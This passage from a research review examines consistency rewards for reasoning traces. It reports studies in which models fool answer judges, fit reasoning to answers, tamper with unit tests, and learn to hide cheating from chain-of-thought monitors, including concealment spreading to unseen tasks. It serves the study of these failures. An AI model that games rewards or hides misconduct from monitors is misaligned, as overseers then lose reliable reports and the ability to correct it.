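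Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources. But if the calculation is right, the important quantity for a consistency checker is its pass rate, whether or not the questions are hard. If 93% of responses pass and the verdict is the only reward, an accepted response gets an advantage of only 0.26, and a pattern must pass more than 93% of the time to be reinforced. If few responses pass, the policy can benefit from even an occasional error by the checker. Adding an outcome reward changes these numbers, because the policy's reward then also depends on whether its answer is right.

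### Mistakes in fluent text

A policy can exploit a judge that has no reference answer by writing ordinary-looking text. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics without planting anything. The judges read the problem and the solution and estimated whether the final answer was correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted mistakes were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, including one in which only the last sum was wrong.

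Larger judges within a model family were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. As the smaller policy trained, a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, a Llama judge with 8 billion went from 28% to 76%, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion went from 27% to 89%.

The frequency of accepted mistakes helps explain why these policies needed no planting. The smaller policy got more than three quarters of its training problems wrong at first, and even the Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong answers. With 64 responses per step, that is about 8 accepted mistakes per step, compared with at most one every 36 steps for the empty patterns at their natural rate. The comparison is loose because Wang used graded rewards and set the acceptance threshold separately, but it suggests that ordinary wrong answers can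 be a larger risk than bizarre text when a judge accepts many of them.

Consistency checkers have no reference answer either, but they can compare a trace with an answer without solving the problem. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) audits a metric that counts a correct solution only if a judge, shown both the reasoning and the answer, approves the reasoning. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of 720 correct solutions, and almost the same shares (93%, 98% and 92%) after the researchers introduced an error by changing a number in the middle of each one.

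Two of the judges rejected many more solutions when the researchers changed only the final answer. When the researchers also replaced the right answer with the wrong one throughout the reasoning, those judges accepted more of the solutions again. This is a serious fault in judges that are supposed to verify reasoning, but it is partly the desired behaviour for a consistency checker, since the second change makes the reasoning and the answer agree. The results suggest that such models may detect a plain contradiction fairly well but still miss an invalid step in reasoning whose conclusion matches the answer.

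Newer models have the same weakness to a smaller degree. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, such as a missing step or a circular argument. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of the flawed solutions as flawed, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, recognised 83.4%. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular argument after crediting it with an equation it did not contain.

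The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answer matched. In four open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activations for a valid final answer with those for an invalid one. Many verdicts flipped, which indicates that the answer influenced the judgement. Mittal and Arike found a similar sign in o4-mini's explanations. When the model wrongly accepted an altered step, it tended to state that the step followed, without the checking language it used when it correctly detected an alteration.

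Some of these flaws don't matter to a consistency checker. Shuffled steps, for instance, can still lead to the stated answer. Missing steps do matter if the checker is supposed to judge whether the reasoning supports the answer, and all nine models did poorly on them. Human labels may not correct this error, because the study's 195 participants were also close to chance on solutions with missing steps.

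## What models learn when consistency is rewarded

A policy receives a consistency reward when its trace matches its answer, regardless of how it produces the match. Even an error-free checker would therefore not establish what the policy had learned.

### Three ways to produce a match

In the kangaroo example, the trace concludes that the animal is in the square and the triangle (option C), but the answer is B, which is correct. The policy could remove this contradiction in three ways. It could follow the reasoning and answer C. It could keep B and write a matching trace that puts the kangaroo in the circle and the square. Or it could keep B and write so little about the picture that nothing in the trace conflicts with it. A penalty for missing conclusions rules out an empty trace, but not one that states a conclusion with hardly any argument.

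The checker's score can rise equally in all three cases. A trace that concludes B could also come from a model that has learned to read the picture properly and whose answer does follow its reasoning, but the text may look the same either way.

Most studies add the consistency reward to an outcome reward, and the combination favours changing the trace whenever the answer is right. Suppose the trace concludes C but the model gives the correct answer, B. Changing the answer to C would gain the consistency reward but lose the outcome reward, while changing the trace to conclude B would earn both. Such cases are common, since Cao and colleagues found that when the trace and answer disagree, the answer is right more often than the trace's conclusion.

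After training with the consistency reward, the model puts the kangaroo in the circle and the square and answers B, which may be a real correction. The traffic cone example is less reassuring. Before this training, the trace cited the cone's smaller apparent size as a sign that it was farther away than the trailer. Afterwards, the trace still describes the cone as smaller, but cites its size and position as reasons to think it is closer. The cone's position near the bottom of the image is a good reason, but its smaller size isn't, so part of the argument looks fitted to the answer.

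Other measurements can help to separate the three:

| What the policy learns | Accuracy | Answer after someone edits the trace | Length and detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer follows the reasoning | Moves towards the accuracy of the trace's conclusions | Changes with the trace | Little change |
| The reasoning fits the answer | Little change | Stays the same | Little change |
| The trace contains less | Little change | Stays the same | Both fall |

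Each measurement needs a baseline from a policy trained on the outcome reward alone. Accuracy is the easiest measurement to obtain, but it also rises if the reasoning improves, which makes it the hardest to interpret.

### Penalising a mismatch

Lin and colleagues train their policy in two stages. The first uses 500 questions and rewards correct formatting and discussion of one option at a time, whether or not the answer is right. (One sentence in their appendix lists an answer reward for this stage, but the main text and the table of reward weights do not.) The second stage uses the remaining questions and drops the reward for discussing options separately. Its reward is

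$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right answer}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{mismatch}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{bad format}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted response earns 1 if it is right and consistent and −1 if it is wrong and inconsistent. The other two combinations both earn 0, so a right answer that the trace contradicts is worth no more than a wrong answer that the trace supports.

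Lin and colleagues also made the questions harder. They split each question into separate statements, and after 100 steps of the second stage they regrouped statements from the easiest half of the questions into new ones. Averaged over law and medicine, the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy were:

| Training | Consistent | Right | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
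| Standard | 75.3% | 61.1% | 51.4% |
| Standard, with harder questions | 82.2% | 61.1% | 55.1% |
| Two stages with the consistency reward | 91.6% | 59.3% | 56.0% |
| Two stages, with harder questions | 91.8% | 61.3% | 58.9% |

The full method raised consistency by 16.5 percentage points over standard training, roughly restoring the untrained model's consistency while keeping the accuracy gained in training. The 7.5% improvement in "final accuracy" in the paper's abstract is the rise in responses that are both right and consistent. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, and without the harder questions it fell by 1.8 points. The harder questions raised consistency by 7 points even without a consistency reward, perhaps because guessing from one familiar option no longer worked.

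Lin and colleagues also tested the models on open-ended questions, which have no options to match, and scored the answers by word overlap with reference answers. Two-stage training without the harder questions scored lower than standard training in both law (23.6 against 26.6) and medicine (18.3 against 19.4). The full method scored higher than standard training in both (27.2 and 22.6), but in medicine, training on the harder questions without the consistency reward produced the same score. The reward by itself therefore didn't improve answers outside the format that the checker could read.

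Professionals who had passed the relevant qualifying exams rated a sample of 50 responses on five-point scales. Compared with standard training, the full method raised average scores from 3.3 to 3.5 for both logical correctness and professional knowledge, and from 3.1 to 3.2 for readability. Lin and colleagues don't report how much individual ratings varied. If their standard deviation was about one point, the difference between two sets of 50 ratings would have a margin of error of about 0.4, so gains this small could be due to chance. The ratings also don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the harder questions.

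The clearest evidence that a policy can satisfy a checker by writing less comes from a test in which Lin and colleagues removed the first stage of the method. Responses became much shorter, and more of them gave a general argument without discussing the options separately. A language model that compared the responses judged these to be of lower quality. Lin and colleagues suggest that the policy may have hidden complex reasoning to avoid penalties. The shorter text could also mean that the policy did less reasoning.

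Replacing the 7-billion-parameter checker with the 1.5-billion one, which had detected only 40% of inconsistencies, also led to simpler and more superficial responses, which were easy for the policy to write and likely to pass. A checker based on regular expressions did even worse. It reduced answer accuracy by 11.4%, and the policy wrote short responses built around the patterns that the checker searched for.

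### Keeping one reward from swamping the other

Cao and colleagues add a continuous consistency score to the task reward, which covers right answers and correct formatting. Simply adding the two causes a problem late in training, when a policy often gets every response in a group right. Suppose all eight responses in a group are right, seven have the same consistency score, and the eighth has a slightly lower one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the eighth response gets an advantage of −2.65 however small the gap is. The update then discourages a correct response because of what may be noise in the checker's score.

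Cao and colleagues therefore normalise the two rewards separately:

$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{r^{\text{task}}_i - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}} + \varepsilon} + \beta\,\frac{r^{\text{cons}}_i - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward within the group. Dividing by $\sigma$ still magnifies small differences in consistency, but $\beta$ then scales them down. For their largest newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5 for mathematics and puzzles and 0.05 for spatial questions. With these values of $\beta$, the eighth response would get −1.32 or −0.13 instead of −2.65.

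The formula also affects their schedule for phasing out the reward. On spatial questions, they introduce the consistency reward at step 200 with a weight of 0.3, halve the weight every 40 steps, and drop the reward once the weight falls below 0.05. But if the weight multiplies the score before normalisation, as the paper describes, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The reward would then keep nearly its full effect for about 100 steps and stop abruptly. The short period and the small $\beta$ may explain why inconsistency on CVBench, the visual perception benchmark, fell by less than a point.

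When Cao and colleagues merged the two rewards instead, inconsistency on MathVista was 0.5%, compared with 6.5% under separate normalisation, but accuracy was also lower, at 68.1% compared with 69.3%. Merging lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks, by about 1 to 3 points. They attribute this loss to the consistency signal dominating late in training, as in the example. However, merging also removed $\beta$, so the comparison doesn't show whether separate normalisation itself helps or whether consistency just needed a smaller weight.

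Using GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward had a similar effect. On CVBench, it reduced inconsistency further than the trained classifier did, but accuracy was lower (75.3% against 78.2%). Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini relied on its own knowledge when scoring responses. Another possibility is that the policy's answers followed its reasoning more often, so it lost some right answers that the reasoning had not supported. This would look like a failure if we measured only accuracy. Their breakdown is consistent with this explanation, since about 2.0 of the 2.9 points of lost accuracy were right answers with inconsistent traces, and only 0.9 were right answers with consistent ones.

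### More consistent wrong answers

The effect on wrong answers is large in two of the three cases for which there is a full breakdown:

| Test | Training | Right, consistent | Right, inconsistent | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | Standard | 45.0% | 13.5% | 24.3% | 17.3% |
| | With consistency reward | 54.4% | 2.0% | 39.7% | 3.9% |
| MathVision | Standard | 9.1% | 1.5% | 30.2% | 59.2% |
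| | With consistency reward | 15.5% | 1.0% | 53.8% | 29.8% |
| PuzzleVQA | Standard | 62.6% | 12.9% | 21.0% | 3.6% |
| | With consistency reward | 73.6% | 2.9% | 22.7% | 1.0% |

On MathVision, nearly four in five of the additional consistent responses were wrong. These responses are not necessarily worse than the ones they replaced, because a teacher or engineer can follow a consistent wrong solution to the step where it fails. This is difficult when the reasoning stops early or supports a different answer.

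The estimate of missing conclusions suggests that the reward mainly taught the policy to finish its solutions, which could account for the rise in accuracy. Consistent MathVision responses were no more likely to be right after the change (22%) than before (about 23%), but only 2% to 3% of inconsistent ones were right. Moving 30% of all responses from the inconsistent group to the consistent one should therefore raise accuracy by about 6 points, almost exactly the observed rise from 10.6% to 16.5%.

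Training with the consistency reward could leave readers worse off if they treat consistency as a sign of quality. On the legal questions, consistent responses were right 65% of the time after standard training but only 58% after training with the reward. A mismatch between reasoning and answer had been a warning sign for many wrong answers. Training with the reward removed that sign from 283 responses, while the number of wrong answers rose by 44.

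On the puzzles, by contrast, right but inconsistent responses fell by 10 points, right and consistent ones rose by 11, and accuracy barely changed. If the policy had only changed its answers to match its old reasoning, many right answers would have become wrong. Its reasoning must therefore have changed, either because it reasoned better or because it fitted the reasoning to answers it could already reach.

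### Rewarding an answer that stays the same

Huang and colleagues avoid a separate checker during training. They shuffle the options, have the policy answer again from the same trace, and add a reward that depends on both answers:

| First and second answers | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 |
| Exactly one right | 0.9 |
| The same wrong option both times | 0.3 |
| Two different wrong options | 0 |

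The added reward depends much more on getting a right answer at least once than on giving the same answer twice. A policy that is right both times receives only 0.1 more than one that changes its answer, although GRPO can magnify that difference when the other rewards in a group are equal. Huang and colleagues chose the reward values by comparing accuracy on MMVU, a video benchmark that also appears in their main results. The chosen setting scored 65.6%, compared with 60.8% for standard GRPO. Some of this gain probably comes from picking the best of several settings, but even the worst setting scored 62.9%. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on three video benchmarks, mostly because of MMVU, and by 1.5 points on two mathematics benchmarks.

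On MMVU, the share of answers that survived shuffling rose from 49.8% after standard GRPO to 74.6%, partly because the policy trained on the same test. The share rose less on TempCompass, from 10.4% to 17.3%, and on VideoMME, from 25.6% to 29.6%.

GPT-4o-mini's consistency judgements are better evidence because they played no part in training. Its consistency scores rose from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU and from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista. The 82.8% is only half a point above the score before reinforcement learning, so on MMVU the method mostly prevented the decline that standard training causes. Human experts also found more consistency than after standard GRPO, but the differences were two and four responses out of 50.

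In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) change the trace instead of the options. They cut it partway through, add slight noise to the image and have the policy finish the response several times. If $N$ is the number of answer options, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of different answers the policy reaches and $c$ a weight, the reward is

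$$r_{\text{con}} = \frac{c\,(N - |\mathcal{A}|)}{N}$$

The argument is that a sound partial solution should lead to one answer, while a flawed one should lead to varying answers. But a policy can also produce stable answers by committing to an option early in the trace, and it earns the same agreement reward even if the answer is wrong. The method worked best when it kept about 80% of the trace and generated four continuations. Combined with GRPO, it raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 63.6% to 64.5%. It gained 7.7 points with another training algorithm, RLOO, but ordinary RLOO had done unusually badly.

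Wang and colleagues also checked for unsound reasoning by hand, comparing 100 right answers from each benchmark with published solutions. The average number with unsound reasoning fell from 25.0 before training to 21.2 afterwards. This measurement is valuable because it doesn't depend on a checker, but the difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. The baseline was also the model before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much the agreement reward added to ordinary training.

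### Ranking the right answers

Jia and colleagues give no extra reward to wrong answers. For each question, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, ranks the right responses by the quality of their reasoning and may declare ties. If $K$ responses are right, and response $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of them and ties with $c_i$, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \frac{1}{2}c_i}{K - 1}$$

Jia and colleagues subtract the group's average score from each response's score and add the result to the outcome reward. Suppose four responses are right, and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last. Their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while every wrong response gets 0. Even the worst right response gets more than any wrong one, and making a wrong answer look well supported does not increase the policy's reward.

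They compared this reward with two that score each response separately. One uses a model trained to judge individual steps, and the other uses gpt-oss-20b to give an overall score. Averaged over five benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | Right | Right and consistent | Right but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| With step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
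| With separate overall scores | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| With group ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

Ranking did best, but the two methods differ in more than how they score. Only the ranking prompt includes the reference answer, and separate scoring also rewards wrong responses with plausible reasoning. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging four times, rewards varied less with ranking than with separate scoring (a variance of 0.016 versus 0.026). Part of this difference may come from the rule that sets the ranking reward to exactly zero when all the right responses tie or fewer than two are right.

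The effect on consistency is clearest on open-ended questions, where accuracy was 44.7% both with the outcome reward alone and with ranking, but inconsistency fell from 14.7% to 2.8%. Most of this fall came from wrong answers, even though the ranking reward never applied to them. Responses that were both wrong and inconsistent fell from 11.6% to 2.4% of the total. The policy seems to have learned to give the answer that its trace reaches, whether or not that answer is correct. Jia and colleagues call this better faithfulness, but their judge measured only whether the answer matched the text of the reasoning, not whether the reasoning produced the answer.

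### Better reasoning or better presentation

Consistency rewards are useful in practice even if they don't improve reasoning. A doctor or lawyer who has to check a model's answer needs a trace that supports it, and these rewards make such traces more common with little loss of accuracy. They can also work with a checker that knows less than the policy. When Lin and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model to reward only error-free responses, the policy reached 57.8% accuracy and 82.3% consistency. Two-stage training, in which the model checked only for consistency, reached 59.3% accuracy and 91.6% consistency on the same questions.

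The stronger claim, that consistency makes the policy reason better, has less support. Cao and colleagues argue that lower inconsistency goes with higher accuracy, and in their main results inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15. But the largest gain in accuracy, from 51.1% to 63.4%, was for their smallest model on PuzzleVQA. Inconsistency there only fell from 100% to 99.9%, so a closer match between reasoning and answer doesn't explain the gain.

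Some rewards described as measures of consistency score little except wording. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) reward word overlap between the trace and the answer, and between the trace and the question. Options B and C in the kangaroo question contain the same words in a different order. If the policy wrote out its chosen option in full, this reward would be the same for B and C, whichever one the trace supported. Fan and colleagues also reward right answers, with five times the weight, but that reward doesn't depend on whether the trace supports the answer.

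How a response presents its answer can also affect the measured rate. Jia and colleagues found that their inconsistency judge wrongly flagged some responses when the options appeared only in the image, because it could not match the answer's letter to an option. A policy that learned to name the option next to its letter would appear more consistent even if its reasoning did not change. This would help readers, but it would not show that the policy relied more on the trace.

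Changing the training questions can reduce inconsistency without a consistency reward. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems, and tested it on the five image benchmarks. Inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%. When they trained it on image questions instead, inconsistency rose to 8.2% and accuracy to 52.9%. A study of a consistency reward should therefore compare it with changing the training questions as well as with standard training.

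The available results support using consistency rewards to get complete traces that agree with their answers, but they are much weaker evidence that the answers depend on those traces. A direct test would edit the conclusions of traces in the same way for two policies, one trained with the consistency reward and one without, and count how often each policy changes its answer. If the reward teaches a policy to follow its reasoning, the policy trained with it should change its answer more often, including on questions it can answer correctly without a trace.

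## Whether models trained against a monitor learn to hide

Most of the evidence that training can teach models to hide something in their traces concerns misbehaviour monitors, not consistency checkers. A misbehaviour monitor looks for bad intent, such as a plan to tamper with a test, while a consistency checker looks for disagreement between the trace and the answer. One can therefore flag a response that the other passes. If a model plans in its trace to tamper with a test and then does so, a consistency checker should pass the response, because the trace and the result agree. It should flag the kangaroo response, which contradicts itself but involves no misconduct.

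The main worry about training against a monitor is that the policy will continue a behaviour but stop showing it in the trace. Much of the literature calls this concealment obfuscation. Whether a consistency reward could also cause it depends on why it happens with monitors.

### Penalising bad intent

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, first tested whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour. They used GPT-4o to monitor OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model of the time as it trained on coding tasks. The model had to add a feature to existing code so that all the unit tests, which check whether the code works, would pass. It found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it read the model's reasoning traces, actions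 and outputs, but only 60% without the traces.

The researchers then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks and deliberately left it able to edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a response as cheating if every test passed but at least one failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This time the monitor read only the trace. When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated increasingly often and wrote openly about it. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case.

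In a second run, the policy earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. It produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the first policy. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the company's summary of the work, concludes that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

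Training against a monitor can reduce cheating and still leave a developer worse off. Suppose a model cheats on 50% of tasks before training and the monitor catches 95% of these cases, while after training it cheats on 30% and the monitor catches 5%. Undetected cheating rises from 2.5% of tasks to 28.5%, while the flagged rate falls from 47.5% to 1.5%. If the developer divided that 1.5% by the 95% recall measured before training, they would estimate that the model cheats on 1.6% of tasks, when the true rate is 30%.

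The same monitor did less damage when it was used only to filter attempts, not to train the policy. Baker and colleagues compared a policy trained against the monitor with one trained without it, letting each attempt a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the policy trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted attempts began to rise quickly, while the other policy's stayed low. By midway, the policy trained without the monitor often failed to produce any attempt that the monitor would accept. A developer would notice this failure but could mistake the first policy's concealed cheating for success. Stopping training against the monitor at the right moment would have given the best policy, but finding that moment requires a measure of cheating that doesn't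 rely on the monitor.

The set-up made concealment fairly easy. A monitor that also read the policy's actions would have seen the edited tests. Cheating that takes several steps to plan may also be hard to carry out without writing the plan down.

### Open models and unfamiliar tasks

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that earlier demonstrations all came from closed company systems. It reproduces concealment in open models on two tasks. One is a set of basic programming problems that the policy can solve honestly. The other is Largest Island, a puzzle set up so that only cheating earns the reward. Concealment appeared in both, so it can arise even when the policy could succeed without cheating. Baker and colleagues' policies could also have solved their tasks honestly.

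The paper also trained probes on the models' activations during the reasoning. Their recall stayed high even after the policy had learned to evade the monitor that read the text. However, the probes probably work only as long as they aren't used in the reward, because earlier research found that models trained directly against activation monitors can learn to evade them too.

A policy trained against a monitor may also hide what it is doing on tasks it never trained on. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's own belief. The models were told to ignore the leak but rewarded for choosing the answer it favoured. They lost some of the reward if a judge found that the trace revealed what they were doing. The researchers trained them on three of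 four such datasets, mixed with ordinary questions, then tested them on the fourth and on medical questions in which the user holds a dangerous false belief. On the training tasks, the models followed the leak almost every time, and the judge flagged almost none of their traces. On the unfamiliar tasks, they continued to follow the leak, and detection stayed near zero.

These results show that concealment can spread, but not how often it does. The published curves are the clearest examples from four runs. When the researchers wrote the leak into the question as ordinary prose instead of marking it off, concealment carried over less strongly, and with Qwen3-8B it carried over to only two of the four held-out datasets. The policy also didn't need written reasoning to follow a leak, and it could not have earned the task reward by obeying its instructions.

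### Penalising only the output

One way to protect traces would be to let the monitor read only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, found that this isn't enough. The reason is visible in the standard update for reinforcement learning. Let $x$ be the prompt, $t$ the trace, $o$ the output, $r$ the task reward and $p$ the penalty from a monitor that reads only the output. In its simplest form, the update follows the average of

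$$\left(r(o) - p(o)\right)\left[\nabla \log \pi(t \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(o \mid x, t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy writes each part, and each gradient $\nabla$ is the change in parameters that would make that part more likely. The penalty multiplies both terms, so it affects the trace although the monitor never read it. If traces that leave out a behaviour tend to lead to clean-looking outputs, training makes those traces more common. The paper also identifies a second mechanism. The same parameters produce the trace and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces as well.

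The paper proposes a mitigation for each mechanism. Developers can stop the penalty from reaching the trace by removing the product of $p(o)$ and the trace's gradient from the update. They can avoid shared parameters by having one model write the trace and another the output. The paper reports that these changes gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

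How much the mitigations helped varied by task. In one, the policy had to submit an answer that it could find only by reading the program that checks it. Using both mitigations completely removed the penalty's effect on the trace and kept the reward high. In another, the answer came from a hint in the prompt. With both mitigations, the traces mentioned the hint about as often as without any penalty, but the reward fell to nearly zero. The third task was to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied to writing out the expanded derivative. When the expanded derivative disappeared from the trace, the policy had stopped writing it, so this task is not really a case of concealment.

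Earlier results from the same project drew criticism for their artificial set-up and small effects. The researchers had changed the correct answers so that only cheating could succeed, and the cheating took little or no reasoning. When a language model served as the judge, its score for how often traces discussed the cheating fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the policy's success rate also fell by 11 percentage points. This could mean that concealment lowers performance, or that the penalty partly worked as intended. The researchers replied that in a run four times as long, the score fell to 0.05 with a success rate of 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. This is only one run, but it suggests the loss in performance may shrink with more training.

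### When training against a detector makes models more honest

Training with a detector can also reduce deception. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a model's activations to detect lies about information in its prompt. The training data consisted of pairs of one truthful and one deceptive response, and the probe's output determined who labelled them. A reliable but expensive labeller judged the responses that the probe flagged, and a cheap labeller, who tended to prefer an undetected lie to the truth, judged the rest. The researchers simulated both labellers. They trained a reward model on the labels and then trained the policy against that model, so the probe affected the reward only indirectly.

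With their settings, the labels favour the lie 73% of the time if the probe passes it and 12% of the time if the probe flags it. If the probe catches a share $R$ of lies, the truth wins in a share

$$0.88R + 0.27(1 - R)$$

of the pairs. This exceeds one half once $R$ passes about 38%, but deception fell substantially across all model sizes only when the probe caught at least 90% of lies. The likely reason is that the reward model can learn to tell the lies that pass from the lies that don't, and to score the former above the truth. A higher recall leaves it fewer examples to learn this from. Hollinsworth and colleagues did find that their reward models preferred undetected lies less strongly when the probe's recall was higher.

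At 99% recall, 34% of a 1-billion-parameter model's responses were undetected lies after training, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. The larger models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning, which explains part of the difference. A cheaper version of the method, which rejects every flagged response instead of sending it to the expensive labeller, worked about as well.

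The method depends on more than high recall. Hollinsworth and colleagues limited how far the policy could move from its starting point, and they trained the probe on data similar to the policy's own training data. When the two datasets differed, the probe could flag more than half of the truthful responses. They also mention another 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which putting a deception probe directly into the reward caused concealment unless the limit on the policy's movement or the penalty was strong enough. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so their results don't show what happens to a reasoning trace.

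### Does the argument carry over to consistency checkers?

These experiments suggest that concealment requires four conditions. The policy must be able to continue the behaviour without writing about it, and training must still reward the behaviour. The checker must pass traces that omit the behaviour. Honest compliance must earn less reward than concealment or be harder to learn. For a consistency reward, the behaviour is reaching an answer by means the trace doesn't report, such as recognising the question, guessing or following a hint.

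The first condition holds on many questions that a model can answer without written reasoning, but less well on problems it can solve only by writing out the steps. The second condition holds whenever training uses an outcome reward, which credits a right answer however the policy found it.

The third condition holds more firmly for a consistency checker than for a misbehaviour monitor. A monitor that passes concealed cheating has made a mistake, and a better monitor might catch it. But even a perfect consistency checker would pass a sound argument for an answer chosen in advance. High recall, which was essential for the lie detector, therefore gives no protection. The policy also doesn't have to find a rare error in the checker, as it did in the experiments on exposure.

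The fourth condition is where the comparison is weakest. In the experiment with leaked information, the policy could not earn the task reward without doing what its instructions forbade. A consistency reward always leaves an honest way to comply, since the policy can simply give the answer that its reasoning reaches. But an honest option existed in Baker and colleagues' tasks too, and the policy still learned to conceal, so what matters is how well the honest option pays. Under the reward that Lin and colleagues use, which gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a mismatch, the two ways of removing a mismatch pay as follows:

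| Mismatch | Reward at first | If the answer changes to fit the trace | If the trace changes to fit the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace right, answer wrong | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trace wrong, answer right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both wrong, with different conclusions | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward favours honest compliance in the first row and, unless the reasoning itself improves, rationalisation in the second. Which effect is stronger depends on how common each kind of mismatch is. For Video-R1-7B on the MMVU video questions, Huang and colleagues found correct reasoning with a wrong answer about seven times as often as the reverse, so a consistency reward should mostly teach that model to follow its reasoning. Cao and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so for their models the reward would more often favour changing the trace. A developer could count both kinds of mismatch before training to estimate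 what the reward will teach. The estimate would be rough, because training shapes a policy's general habits rather than its response to each question separately.

The table also omits an honest option, a trace stating that the model recognises the answer but can't derive it. A checker that looks only for contradictions should pass such a trace, while one that requires support for the answer should flag it. The stricter checker is better for a reader who wants a justification, but training against it penalises the model for accurately describing how it reached the answer and rewards it for inventing an argument.

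On an exam question, such an invention does little harm, because the answer is right and the reader can check the argument. The harm is greater when the mismatch is a sign of misconduct. For example, some of Wang, Joshi and colleagues' models added a minus sign to their answers to exploit a reward that accepted any negative number. A consistency reward would penalise this, and the model could respond either by dropping the minus sign or by writing reasoning that ends in a negative number. In the second case, it would still exploit the flaw, but there would be no mismatch for the consistency checker to detect.

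Consistency rewards are therefore likely to produce some rationalised traces, especially on questions that the policy can answer without written reasoning. There is much weaker evidence that they would teach a policy to hide misconduct. A consistency reward does not penalise a trace that admits to cheating, as long as the trace matches the answer.

### The experiment that would decide it

Researchers can tell honest compliance from rationalisation only if they know what caused each answer. They could add hints to the questions, make the hints right often enough that following them increases the outcome reward, and train two sets of policies from the same starting model, one with only the outcome reward and the other with a consistency reward as well. After training, they would test whether a policy uses the hint by switching it to a different option and seeing whether the answer changes with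 it. They would then count how many of the traces behind hint-driven answers mention the hint.

If the consistency reward causes concealment, policies trained with it should follow hints as often as policies trained without it but mention them less. If the reward makes policies follow their reasoning, those trained with it should either follow hints less often or mention them at least as often. The experiment would need several training runs with the reward and several without. It would also need some questions that the policy can't answer without reasoning, because the effect is probably different on those questions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

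Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, come closest, but they work in the opposite direction. They add a stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a question $X$, a trace $T$ and an output $Y$ is the average

$$I(T; Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid X, T)}{P(Y \mid X)}\right]$$

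The reward is zero if reading the trace doesn't help to predict the output. It needs neither a monitor nor labels, so the model isn't trained against a checker's verdict. Bakker and Anwar tested it on models whose traces had become less informative in one of three ways, including training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in every case. In models with undamaged traces, the reward made unsafe responses easier to predict, made the trace more relevant to the final answer, and increased consistency between trace and output.

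This shows that rewarding informative traces can raise consistency, but it doesn't show that rewarding consistency makes traces more informative. Mutual information also shares a weakness with consistency, since a trace that merely announced the answer would, in principle, predict the output very well without explaining it. Still, the result shows that some damage from training against a monitor can be repaired, which would make a failed experiment with consistency rewards less harmful.

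### Keeping traces out of the reward

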